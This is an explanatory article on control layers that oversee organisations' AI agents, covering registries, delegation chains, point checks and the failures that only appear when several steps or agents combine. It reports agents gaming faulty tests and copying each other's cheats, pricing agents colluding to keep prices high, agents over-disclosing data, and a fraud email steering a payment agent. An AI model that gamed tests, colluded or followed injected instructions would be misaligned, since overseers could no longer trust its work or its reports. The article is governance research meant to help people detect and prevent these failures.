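# Holistic control layers for AI systems: what they check, who runs them and how they are audited

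## What a control layer is and how it differs from a single safety check

A holistic control layer is a set of checks, records and powers to intervene that sits outside an organisation's AI systems and covers all of them. Interest in such layers grew as companies moved from a few chatbots to large numbers of AI programs that act on their own. In *Lack of AI Agent Oversight Brings Dueling Approaches*, the industry analyst Dunlap (2026) describes firms struggling with "hundreds or thousands" of these programs, which different teams built on different platforms with inconsistent security. The term has no agreed definition, and researchers, auditors and software vendors also use "control plane", "control stack" and "intervention layer" for overlapping but different things.

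A developer trains a model on data to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as a paragraph. On its own, the model changes nothing outside the conversation. An agent is a model connected to tools, which let it take actions as well as produce text. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, such as "create payment, supplier 4471, 18,400 euros". *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes an agent in business use as a planner, an executor and a set of tools, working under authority given to it by a person, a service or another agent.

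Most safeguards for AI are point checks, which assess one thing at one moment. A prompt filter checks what a user types, an output classifier checks what the model writes, and a release test checks a system before it goes into service.

### One payment, three safeguards

Suppose an employee in accounts asks an AI agent to pay the March invoice from the company's printing supplier. The agent finds the invoice in a shared mailbox, in an email from a fraudster who claims that the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. The agent updates the supplier's record, sends 18,400 euros to the new account and replies that the invoice is paid.

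The prompt filter correctly allows the employee's sentence, which is an ordinary office request. Some filters also scan the documents an agent retrieves, but a fraudulent notice of new bank details contains nothing forbidden and looks like a genuine one.

The output classifier checks the agent's reply. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) describes the usual mechanism, in which a second model scores the text and a safe alternative replaces it if the score passes a threshold. A polite confirmation of payment would score close to zero, so it would not be replaced. The money has also already left by the time the classifier receives the reply.

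A control layer sits between the agent and the payment system and receives the tool call. In *From Guardrails to Governance*, Parwani (2026) lists what the layer should check: which tools the agent can reach, which operations it may perform, what range of values is acceptable and under what conditions. The list is sensible, though it comes from a seller, since Parwani is a head of product in AI security. The payment might still pass if the layer checked only these things. The agent is allowed to post payments, the employee is allowed to authorise the sum, and the account matches the supplier's record because the agent has just changed that record. The fraud is visible only in the sequence of an outside email, new bank details and a payment, all within minutes. A layer that has kept the earlier steps can hold any payment to an account the agent changed in the same session, ask a second person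 to confirm it, and record why it held the payment.

Companies already run software that decides who may do what, and one might expect that software to catch the fraud. Tallam gives five reasons why it would not:

- It judges single requests and has no notion of a plan.
- It checks one identity, usually that of the latest caller, and so loses the delegation chain, the line of people and agents through which the agent received its authority.
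- It states permissions in absolute terms and cannot readily express "everything the planner may do, minus these".
- It keeps no memory of earlier requests.
- It answers yes or no, where the payment needed "wait".

Tallam's practical route is to keep an existing policy language for the part of the decision that concerns a single request, and to wrap it in logic that supplies the memory and the richer answers.

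The control layer also has blind spots. If the fraudster had persuaded a clerk to change the bank details by telephone a month earlier, the session would contain no warning and the payment would go out. The layer also catches only what somebody has written a rule for. Tallam treats a model's inaccurate summaries as a matter of model quality and leaves them out of scope. Point checks are therefore still needed. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) treats even checks on live actions as one layer of a broader system, since some controls belong in model choice, network isolation or the design of human work. The paper argues that an agent with poorly set limits and broad access to tools usually stays unsafe however well its actions are filtered.

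### Four tests

The payment case suggests a working definition. An arrangement of software, people and procedures counts as a control layer if it passes four tests:

- It covers every AI system in scope, including those that outside vendors supply.
- It takes earlier steps into account when it judges the present one.
- It can change, delay or stop an action before the action takes effect.
- It leaves evidence from which someone else can reconstruct the decision, the authority behind it and the result.

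Memory matters because a series of steps can cause harm even when each step is acceptable on its own. Separate systems can also cause harm together. In a simulation of credit decisions, *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) found that the combined outcome could break the limit on unequal treatment even when every local check passed.

Four things that organisations often count as control do not meet this definition. One is the model gateway, a shared entry point through which a company's programs send requests to AI models.

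| | Covers all systems in scope | Remembers earlier steps | Can intervene | Leaves evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Only systems that report to it | Yes | No | In part: events, but often not the authority behind them |
| Model gateway | Only model requests that pass through it | Usually not | Yes, on model requests; not on actions that bypass it | In part: requests and replies |
| Written AI policy | Yes, on paper | No | No | No |
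| Release test | One version of one system | Only within the test | It can hold back a release, not a live action | Yes, about the test; none about live use |

A dashboard is the most tempting substitute for a control layer. An article from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, describes most company deployments as having "instrumentation without intervention", meaning staff can find out what happened but cannot interrupt what is about to happen. A gateway comes closest to being a control layer, and it would be closer still if it also kept session histories and handled tool calls.

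A company can own all four and have something in every column of the table, and the fraudulent payment will still go through, because the history is in the dashboard, the power to block is in the gateway, and nothing connects them. The tests apply to the whole arrangement at the moment of decision. ISACA similarly notes that many of the parts are already on the market, in identity management and in gateways for ordinary software, but most organisations have not yet solved the problem of joining them into one working decision layer.

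### Where the idea comes from

The earliest precursor of the control layer is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The study required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every attempt and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

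The study then showed how a commercial system of the day failed. The Honeywell hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check while the operating system worked on the user's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Both faults can recur with agents. A tool call that bypasses the control layer goes unchecked, as the operating system's work did. A layer that relies on a large language model to judge actions cannot meet the requirement that a monitor be small enough to test completely. Anderson also saw little chance of securing a system by retrofit, which is a reason to doubt layers added to agents already in service.

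Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, generalized the requirement that the check must always run. Under their principle of complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object for authority. The principle, they wrote, "forces a system-wide view of access control", which includes start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They were also suspicious of shortcuts such as storing the result of an earlier check, which the system must then update whenever somebody's authority changes.

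The tests for memory and evidence have precursors in the same paper. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a system named ADEPT that tracked the secrecy level of all the data that went into a file and gave the file the highest level found in that data. They also discuss mechanisms that record a breach instead of preventing it, but warn that a clever attacker may be able to undo the record, a concern that still applies.

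Another of their principles counts against a control layer. They advise designers to minimise any mechanism that all users share and depend on, because a mistake in it harms everyone, and a control layer is such a mechanism. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the highest-value target in the system, since whoever controls it controls the authority of every agent. The book recommends protecting the layer with its own controls: several people must approve any policy change, nobody can alter the log, and administrator rights last only as long as a task needs them.

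The word "plane" in "control plane" comes from computer networking. *The Road to SDN* (Feamster, Rexford and Zegura) explains that a network's control plane decides how to handle traffic, while its data plane forwards it. Conventional routers combined the two, which made it very hard to find configuration errors or predict how the network would behave. From the early 2000s, engineers separated them, and eventually a single control program could direct many devices. The analogy with AI is good in that respect but weaker in another, because a switch applies the rules that the control program installs, whereas an agent generates its own next step. A control plane for agents therefore has to evaluate proposed actions that its designers did not specify.

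### The industry's "agent control plane"

Software companies and their analysts have adopted the term "control plane" from networking. In December 2025, Leslie Joseph of the market research firm Forrester published *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market*, which defines an agent control plane as one that "inventories, governs, orchestrates, and assures heterogeneous AI agents across vendors and domains". The post also invites vendors to brief Forrester's analyst. Joseph separates the control plane from the tools developers use to build agents and from orchestration, the software that fits agents into business processes. Joseph argues that supervision has to stay outside both so that people can still step in when an agent or its platform behaves unpredictably, and compares this to JPMorgan, where a risk function validates models independently of the teams that build them.

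Vendors adopted the label at about the same time. Microsoft (2025) introduced its product Agent 365 as "the control plane for AI agents", with five capabilities: registry, access control, visualization, interoperability and security. Microsoft (2026) released it for general sale on 1 May. By July, according to Airia (2026), itself a vendor, Forrester's list had grown to 33 vendors. The newer Forrester definition that Airia quotes describes a platform "above and across" a company's agents and no longer mentions orchestration. Standards lag behind the products. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack*, from March 2026, compares the field to the dial-up internet.

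Dunlap reports a continuing dispute over whether the control plane belongs inside or outside orchestration. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) places it inside and calls orchestration the "action-time control plane", because tool permissions, approval gates and ways to reverse an action can all attach there. That suits a company whose agents all run on one platform. If the agents come from several vendors, only a layer outside the platforms can cover them all, and it still needs some access inside each platform. ISACA warns that if a provider does not expose the chain of steps, meaningful intervention may be impossible.

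### A narrow sense and a wide one

Tallam's architecture provides control in the narrow sense of governing what agents do while they run. It does not cover model training, and it directs existing network and identity systems rather than replacing them. Tallam has built the core of the decision engine and measured its decision time at a few millionths of a second, but has not yet tested the full system on a benchmark with live agents.

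Perrier's Alignment Control Stack is an example of the wide sense. It has ten layers: physical infrastructure, system software, AI framework, model architecture, training, behavioural output, interpretability, preference and reward, interaction among agents, and societal impact. Voltage regulation belongs to the bottom layer, an output filter to the sixth and legislation to the top. Perrier argues for bringing the layers together mainly because they interfere with one another. For instance, badly prepared training data can undermine a sophisticated filter one layer up.

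Perrier illustrates the coupling with a small model of two layers. In training, the model's internal parameters w change by a chosen correction u plus random noise:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

In use, a safety score y gives a noisy reading of those parameters, with fixed weights c:

y(t) = c·w(t) + noise

A controller adjusts training, while an estimator infers the hidden parameters from the observed scores. If the system is linear, the noise follows a bell curve and the objective is quadratic, a standard theorem of control theory lets engineers design the two separately and still get the best combined result. Large language models don't neatly meet any of these conditions. Perrier acknowledges the complexity but argues that approximate models can still yield useful bounds. However, this is a position paper, and it uses only a toy example.

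The stack is most useful as a map of where controls can go. A company that rents its models cannot add controls to most of the lower half, because hardware, architecture and training belong to the provider. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes a more practical distinction between a "fleet control plane", which registers, monitors and can quarantine agents, and the broader "governance control plane" it is part of, which also covers data, models and the institutions around them.

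"Control layer" here means something close to that larger plane, seen from the viewpoint of the organisation that runs it. It governs the actions of AI systems in use, and it includes the people who own it, respond to its alarms, can stop a system and audit the result. "Agent control plane" means only the software part. Hardware, training and law matter where they limit what the layer can do or set requirements it must meet.

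## Deciding whether single checks are enough

A control layer is worth having only if separate checks, each working as designed, can still let through something the organisation forbids. In the simplest, two-step case, an agent is allowed to read confidential files because it prepares reports from them, and to send email because it delivers the reports. It reads a file on a pending deal, then emails a summary to someone outside the company. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that inspecting either step alone does not reveal the violation.

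Point checks miss this leak, as they missed the fraudulent invoice, because they judge one thing at a time. An instruction in the prompt makes the leak less likely but cannot prevent it, and removing the agent's permission to send email would stop the reports as well as the leak. Human approval helps if the reviewer knows what the agent read earlier, but Kaptein and colleagues doubt that a reviewer with a lot of context to read and little time will do more than rubber-stamp the request.

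A check that keeps a record of the session can stop this leak by holding any email to an outside address once the agent has read a confidential file. Somebody has to list the dangerous combinations of actions first. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that such a check blocks every prohibited outcome if, for each one, the list contains at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. In its tests, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data-stealing attacks from 0% to 39.9%.

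Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on live agents in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. They allowed a calendar agent to share some information, up to a total limit. With no guard, an agent built on Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every single action was permitted. A guard that compared each action with the agent's stated purpose made almost no difference, with 20 of 60 runs still over the limit. A guard that added up the disclosures kept every run within the limit and blocked none of the harmless runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports from internal use of a long-running model that a sequence of steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve, even when each step looks acceptable.

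Some violations do not show even in a complete record of a single run. Suppose a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. It offers ten o'clock when the hidden appointment is an ordinary meeting, and eleven o'clock when it is a confidential interview. Either offer is harmless alone, and only a comparison of the two runs shows that the hidden reason affected the choice. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks only single runs and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this kind. Because the rule forbids only differences between runs, each run passes when checked alone.

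Nine language models also judged the case. When they judged one step at a time, eight of them never blocked the assistant in 30 trials. When they received both runs together, eight of the nine flagged the violation every time. A designer can sometimes remove the problem instead of monitoring for it. If the assistant must always offer the earliest free slot, the permitted information determines the answer, and a check on a single run is enough.

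*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. For example, if accessing an account requires both an account number and a security code reset, one agent might be able to look up the number and another to reset the code.

### A proof from lending

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* gives a counterexample from credit decisions. Its authors work at Santander AI Lab, and it presents ARIA, a proposed control architecture for financial firms. Two groups of applicants have the same distribution of true creditworthiness, but members of one group have "thin files", meaning short credit histories, so the lender's estimates for them are less certain. Each scoring component i gives applicant x from group g a cautious score:

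score = μᵢ(x) − λᵢ·s(g) + noise

Here μᵢ(x) is the component's estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness, s(g) is the uncertainty of the data on the applicant's group, and λᵢ is the weight the component gives to that uncertainty. The noise has mean zero. The component approves the loan if the score reaches its threshold τᵢ.

For example, two applicants might both have an estimate of 0.60, with λ set at 0.3. The first applicant has an uncertainty of 0.30 and scores 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51. The thin-file applicant has an uncertainty of 0.65 and scores 0.60 − 0.195 = 0.405. If the threshold were 0.45, only the first would get the loan.

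The local check tests whether two applicants with the same score and the same decision context receive the same decision. They always do, because the component only compares the score with a fixed threshold, so every component passes on every decision. But the scores of the whole thin-file group are lower by λ times the difference in uncertainty, so a smaller share of that group reaches the threshold. If the lender limits the gap between approval rates, the system can exceed that limit without failing any check.

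The proof is sound, but it does not depend on having many components. One component alone would produce the same kind of gap, and a lender could find it by comparing that component's approval rates for the two groups. The proof shows that checks on individual decisions do not guarantee an acceptable total. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) had already addressed the harder case, in which each classifier is fair when assessed in isolation. It showed that such classifiers can form an unfair system, and that components which seem unfair can sometimes form a fair one. A lender with several components therefore has to measure the combined result.

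The Santander researchers then simulated 200 components over 400 steps and repeated the run with 20 random seeds. All the components responded to the same signal about losses on the loan portfolio and became more cautious over time. The gap in approval rates grew from 0.05, the limit, to 0.41, but the local checks recorded no violation. In a second version, a monitor measured the gap across all the components. Whenever the gap exceeded the limit, the system reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and applied a correction proportional to the excess. This held the gap at 0.052.

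Much of this is idealised. The components are formulas, not language models, and the simulation raises their caution on average, so a widening gap is built in. The monitor reads the exact gap, with no delay and no errors in the group labels, and the simulation leaves out the cost of lost business. The limit of 0.05 is a modelling choice with no legal standing. The figures illustrate the mechanism and should not serve as estimates of what would happen at a bank.

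### Six types of joint failure

ARIA distinguishes six ways that acceptable parts can produce an unacceptable whole. The distinction is useful because each type leaves traces in a different place.

| Type | How it arises | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Individual decisions pass, but their total breaks a limit | Approval rates diverge between two groups | Differences in results between groups |
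| Interaction | Agents adapt to one another's choices | Pricing agents keep prices high | Prices and timing |
| Shared environment | Agents react to the same signal without coordinating | Many agents cut lending to one sector at once | Exposures that shift together |
| Information between agents | Agents pass on data through messages or shared memory | Confidential data reaches an agent with no right to it | Records of messages and memory |
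| Permissions | Valid permissions add up to an unauthorised chain of actions | An agent reads a secret file, then sends an email | The sequence of permissions used |
| Accountability | No component or owner can answer for the joint result | Three agents contribute to a refusal that nobody can explain | Missing owners and missing records |

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with real models. In one, agents in a pricing game matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, even though they couldn't exchange messages. In another, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and each tried to secure its place by sending requests at high frequency. In one run they submitted 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic's explanation is that agents built on the same model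 tend to act alike, so when one makes a bad decision, many others make it too.

Using agents from different vendors might reduce collusion, but not reliably. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of similar, patient pricing agents kept prices above the competitive level, and that differences between agents generally weakened this effect. However, a difference in model size could strengthen it, because the smaller model followed the larger one's price.

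### Cheating that spreads between agents

The most detailed evidence concerns information that passes between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, where an agent usually means one model session that submitted work. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. They were instructed not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

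Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. In other experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic label marked code that passed the visible tests as accepted. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. With gpt-4.1, a single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%. A release test that examines each agent alone would miss nearly all of this cheating.

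Rejecting the bad code did not stop the cheating either. Vaid added an AI reviewer, a typical point check, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then worked with that record cheated. The timing of warnings also mattered. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record had already marked as accepted. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

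Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent received unlabelled code from six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents gave warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents solved two problems in one conversation. On the second problem, 70% of those that had an accepted cheat in view during the first cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%.

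All the tasks were programming problems, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about four fifths of the agents used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, the ranking of models is not stable, so choosing a better model may not remove the need for a layer. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten code samples from an agent that had learned to cheat in training. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one type of cheat in 85% of submissions, while GPT-5.5 copied it in fewer than 1%. Pandey and colleagues found that an agent built on Gemma-4 never exceeded the disclosure limit, but they warn that such good behaviour is specific to the model and may not carry over to the next one.

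### When point checks are enough

A museum's chatbot that answers questions about opening hours does not need a control layer. It has no tools and no confidential data, and a wrong answer means somebody wastes a trip. It only returns text, so an output classifier covers everything it does. A control layer would have no earlier actions to remember and no other agents to compare it with.

For systems with tools, the money and time that extra checks add vary widely. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which uses a language model to judge critical operations by coding agents, added 38% to the cost of a task and 79% to the time (from 60 to 108 seconds). An older system in the same comparison more than quadrupled both, while a purely rule-based one added very little. *StepGuard* (2026) takes about 0.6 seconds per action it checks, or 7% of total task time. *AgentGuard* (2026), which gives coding agents guardrails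 learned from earlier failures, added 2.5% to the cost and 3.9% to the time. Added cost and time are therefore a fair objection to a layer that calls a language model at every step, but a weak one to a layer that mostly applies fixed rules. These figures leave out the staff who write the rules and answer the alarms, and the good work that a check stops by mistake. Hu and colleagues found that agents reviewing code reduced cheating but also rejected some genuine solutions.

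A layer can also break, and everything that depends on it then breaks too. Google Cloud's central system, Service Control, checks requests against policies and quotas. On 12 June 2025 somebody accidentally added a policy with blank fields. According to Google's incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes, the policy reached every region within seconds, and the program that checked it crashed repeatedly. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* lists OpenAI, Shopify and Mailchimp among the companies affected. Service Control was not built for AI agents, but a control layer occupies the same position. The outage is the kind of harm Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind when they warned against mechanisms that all users share.

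Using fewer agents avoids some of the problem, because each added agent is another source of harmful combinations. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises teams to start with the simplest arrangement that could work.

### A decision procedure

An organisation can settle most cases by working through four points in order.

1. Number of agents. If the system only returns text and holds no confidential data, use point checks and go straight to the stakes. If it is a single agent with tools, list the permitted actions that would do harm in combination. If there are none, check each action separately. Otherwise, use a check that remembers the session.
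2. Shared data or tools. If several agents share data, memory, tools or a feedback signal, measure their combined behaviour and control what enters the shared memory. If they share nothing, control them separately, unless a law or policy limits their combined result, as it may in lending.
3. Reversibility. If an action is hard to undo, the control must be able to hold it before it takes effect. If staff can undo it cheaply, a review afterwards may be enough.
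4. Stakes. If a mistake could cost someone a loan, a job or a large sum of money, measure results across all decisions and keep evidence that an outsider can check, even for a single system without tools. If little is at stake, choose the cheapest control that the other answers allow.

A low-risk answer to one question should not cancel a high-risk answer to another. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* applies the same principle to its risk profiles, where a low value elsewhere cannot offset access to payments or the right to take irreversible actions. The agent that paid the fraudulent invoice worked alone, but it could send money that would be hard to recover. The answers also go out of date. When a museum chatbot starts selling tickets, it has acquired a tool, and its owner should go through the four points again.

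## Listing the agents and turning rules into checks

A control layer can hold an action only if it covers the agent concerned and has a rule that the action breaks. Setting one up therefore starts with two jobs: listing the agents together with what each may do, and turning the organisation's written rules into checks. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* places both at the head of a nine-part bundle, the smallest version of its ARIA architecture that a financial firm could put into service:

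1. An agent registry with each agent's identity, version, owner, purpose, underlying model and place of use.
2. An authority matrix of permitted actions, by agent, workflow, tool, type of data and jurisdiction.
3. A graph of the dependencies among agents.
4. Operating rules for each workflow, derived from the firm's principles, with thresholds at which a collective outcome goes to a person.
5. Monitors for combined results, such as approval rates across all lending agents.
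6. Live records of tool calls, delegated decisions, data shared between agents and actions that reach the edge of an agent's authority.
7. A containment policy that links alarms to graded responses, from closer watching to shutdown.
8. A procedure for turning incidents and near misses into new versions of the rules.
9. Regular exercises that keep human overseers competent.

The bundle is a proposal that the Santander researchers have not tested in a working bank. Its order is sound, though, because the last five parts depend on the first four. For example, a monitor can add up agents' decisions only if someone has listed the agents, and a containment policy can reduce their authority only if someone has recorded what it is.

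### What a registry records

Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and experts and found near-universal agreement that a registry has to come first. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells governance software. Their interviewees wanted to know which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. They also wanted a card for each agent, with its tools, its degree of autonomy and evidence that it holds only the permissions it needs. An entry for the agent that paid the fraudulent invoice might look like this:

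| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity and version | Invoice agent, version 3.2 |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable |
| Approval | Finance systems manager, 4 September |
| Purpose | Pay invoices from registered suppliers |
| Model | Name, version and provider |
| Place of use | Finance platform, company cloud |
| Tools and data | Shared mailbox, supplier records, payment system |
| Credentials | Its own account |
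| Permissions | Read invoices, edit supplier records, pay up to 20,000 euros, until 31 March |
| Autonomy | Acts alone within its limits |
| Status | Active, last used yesterday |

Even this short entry shows that one agent is allowed both to edit supplier records and to pay suppliers, the combination the fraudster exploited. Anyone who had to justify each permission against the agent's stated purpose would probably have questioned the permission to edit.

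"Registry" can also mean a directory that publishes agents and tools so that others can find them. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five designs, most of which serve this purpose. One of the five uses "agent card" for a file that describes an agent's own abilities, whereas Elsayed and Jones use the term for a governance record. A published list of abilities does not show what an organisation has permitted, so it cannot replace an internal registry.

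### How many organisations can list their agents

Few organisations keep an up-to-date registry. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025 for *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). Of these respondents, 21% had a real-time registry and another 32% had records that lag behind. A further 32% planned to build a registry within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. The identity software company Strata paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

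A second survey by the association drew 418 responses in January 2026 and was sponsored by Token Security, which sells tools for discovering agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68% were highly confident in their visibility. A company that found its unknown agents last spring may have good reason to be confident now, so the two figures need not conflict, although the press release presents them as a contradiction. But 41% had found such agents several times, which suggests that a single clean-up is not enough.

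Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports milder results from a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. Among the companies that had deployed AI quickly, 25% had lost visibility, control or agent permissions.

Columbus (2026) reports in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* that one customer of the security vendor CrowdStrike switched on agent discovery and found 18,000 agents on its machines, though it had approved only 300. CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 were unsanctioned. The total also depends on what counts as one agent. Microsoft's discovery tool counts each combination of user, device and type of agent, so a thousand engineers who run the same coding assistant on two laptops each would add 2,000 to the total. An organisation should decide what it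 counts as one agent before it compares its registry with other figures.

### Finding the agents nobody registered

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) examines why ordinary security tools miss unregistered agents. A network log shows that a laptop contacted a model provider but not which program did so, and it shows nothing when the model runs on the laptop. A software inventory lists installed products, so it misses an agent that an employee writes as a short script with no installer.

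Behaviour doesn't reliably identify an agent either. An agent typically holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands, but so does an administrator's automation script. Canale and Soulis use the term "behavioural twin" for the same program as the agent, connected to a service without AI. A rule based only on the pattern of processes and connections can't distinguish the twin from the agent, because the pattern is identical.

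Agent Detector, an open-source tool for Windows, looks at both what a program does and what it is. It checks which program is connected to a known AI service, whether that program also runs commands, what is installed, how it is configured and what ran recently. Commercial products leave far more traces than home-made agents. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, left all six kinds of trace that the tool looks for, while a short Python script that behaved the same way left only a connection and a command shell.

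Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads, and repeated the test five times. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every behavioural twin, while Agent Detector flagged none and found every agent in most runs. But it can identify some providers only while the computer stores the result of looking up their names, which lasts one to five minutes, and an agent that worked intermittently appeared in about one scan in three. It also missed very short-lived agents and those inside a Linux subsystem on the same machine. The test is too small to give detection rates for a company, but it shows that an hourly scan needs a continuous source beside it, such as a log of every program that looks up an AI service and then opens a shell.

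Searching laptops will not find agents that run entirely in the cloud. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, describes agents that staff build inside customer databases and project trackers. These agents often run on an employee's credentials and bypass controls on devices and identities, so the search also has to include the administration pages of such products.

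A discovered agent still needs an owner. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a scheduled process that compares activity records with the registry. When it finds an unlisted system, it opens a pending entry, prompts an administrator to assign an owner and a risk level, and logs the scan. It can find only systems that send activity records somewhere it can read. In a CrowdStrike demonstration that Columbus describes, the company's product found an engineer's agent and registered it with an identity service without human involvement. That saves work, but software cannot decide whether the company wants the agent, so an automatic entry should start as pending and give the agent no new permissions.

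### Mapping what agents share

ARIA's dependency graph records what agents share, which a list of agents has no place for. Each agent is a point, and a line joins two agents if one delegates to the other, they exchange messages, or they share memory, a model, a tool or a feedback signal.

Suppose an onboarding agent writes new suppliers' bank details to a database, and the invoice agent reads the account number from that database before paying. The two agents never exchange messages, and each has its own registry entry and a different owner. Only the graph shows that anyone who can mislead the onboarding agent can redirect payments. Elsayed and Jones report that practitioners want to follow such connections to the second and third degree to see what a failing or compromised agent would affect. The graph also shows how many agents depend on the same model and might therefore make the same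 mistake at once.

A graph drawn at design time goes out of date when agents choose their own tools and partners. Elsayed and Jones suggest generating agent cards directly from the platforms agents run on, and the same data could update the graph. The live records in ARIA's sixth part can then reveal unplanned connections.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

An agent's tools determine what it can do, and the organisation decides what it may do. ARIA calls the first capability and the second authority. The payment system may accept any sum, for example, while the agent has authority for small ones. ARIA expresses the relation as two filters:

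actions the agent may take alone = A(C(D))

D is everything the agent can do. Filter C removes whatever the firm's principles prohibit, and filter A then removes whatever this agent isn't authorized to do in its current role and context. An action that passes C but fails A goes to a person, who may approve it, while an action that fails C stays prohibited no matter who asks.

ARIA describes five levels of authority, from agents whose every output a person reviews to agents whose work people check only afterwards. It warns that a single level hides too much about an agent, and recommends separately recording factors such as how much money is involved, whether an action is reversible and how sensitive the data is. Each increase in an agent's authority needs documented human approval, even if the agent has a good record, but a violation can reduce its authority at once.

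Matters become harder when authority passes through several hands. Tallam treats the delegation chain as a sequence in which each person or agent i holds a set of permissions Kᵢ. The effective authority at the end is the intersection of all the sets, counting only permissions that have not expired:

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Suppose an employee asks a planning agent to deal with some invoices, and the planning agent passes the work to an executing agent.

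| | Read | Send | Draft | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Yes | Yes | No | Up to 10,000 euros |
| Planning agent | Yes | No | Yes | Up to 2,000 euros |
| Executing agent | Yes | No | No | Up to 5,000 euros |
| **Effective authority** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** | **Up to 2,000 euros** |

Reading remains permitted because all three hold that permission. Sending is excluded because neither agent holds it, and drafting is excluded because only the planning agent does. A payment limit covers all payments up to that sum, so the three sets share only payments up to 2,000 euros. The executing agent's limit of 5,000 euros makes no difference here, though it might in another chain.

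Tallam also imposes a stricter rule that nobody can delegate a permission they don't have. It would reject two entries in the table as malformed: the planning agent's right to draft, which the employee lacks, and the executing agent's limit of 5,000 euros, which exceeds the planning agent's 2,000. Removing the first and lowering the second doesn't change the result. But the stricter rule catches the mistake when somebody grants the permission instead of when an agent tries to use it.

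Every permission in Tallam's model also has an expiry time, and a delegated permission cannot outlast the original. If the planning agent's right to pay ends at five o'clock, the executing agent cannot pay at ten past, even if its own permission was set to expire later. Short expiry times also matter because the model records what each party held at the moment of delegation. If the employee loses the right to pay an hour later, the chain still contains that right until it expires or somebody revokes it by other means.

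The intersection rule addresses an old security problem called the confused deputy, in which someone gets a program with more authority than they have to act for them. A governance professional in healthcare described a current version to Elsayed and Jones. An employee with access to patients' records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who lacks that access, and the colleague can then obtain the records through the agent. If the chain starts with the colleague who makes the request, the rule blocks access to the records. If the agent runs under its creator's account, the chain starts with the creator instead, and the rule wrongly allows access.

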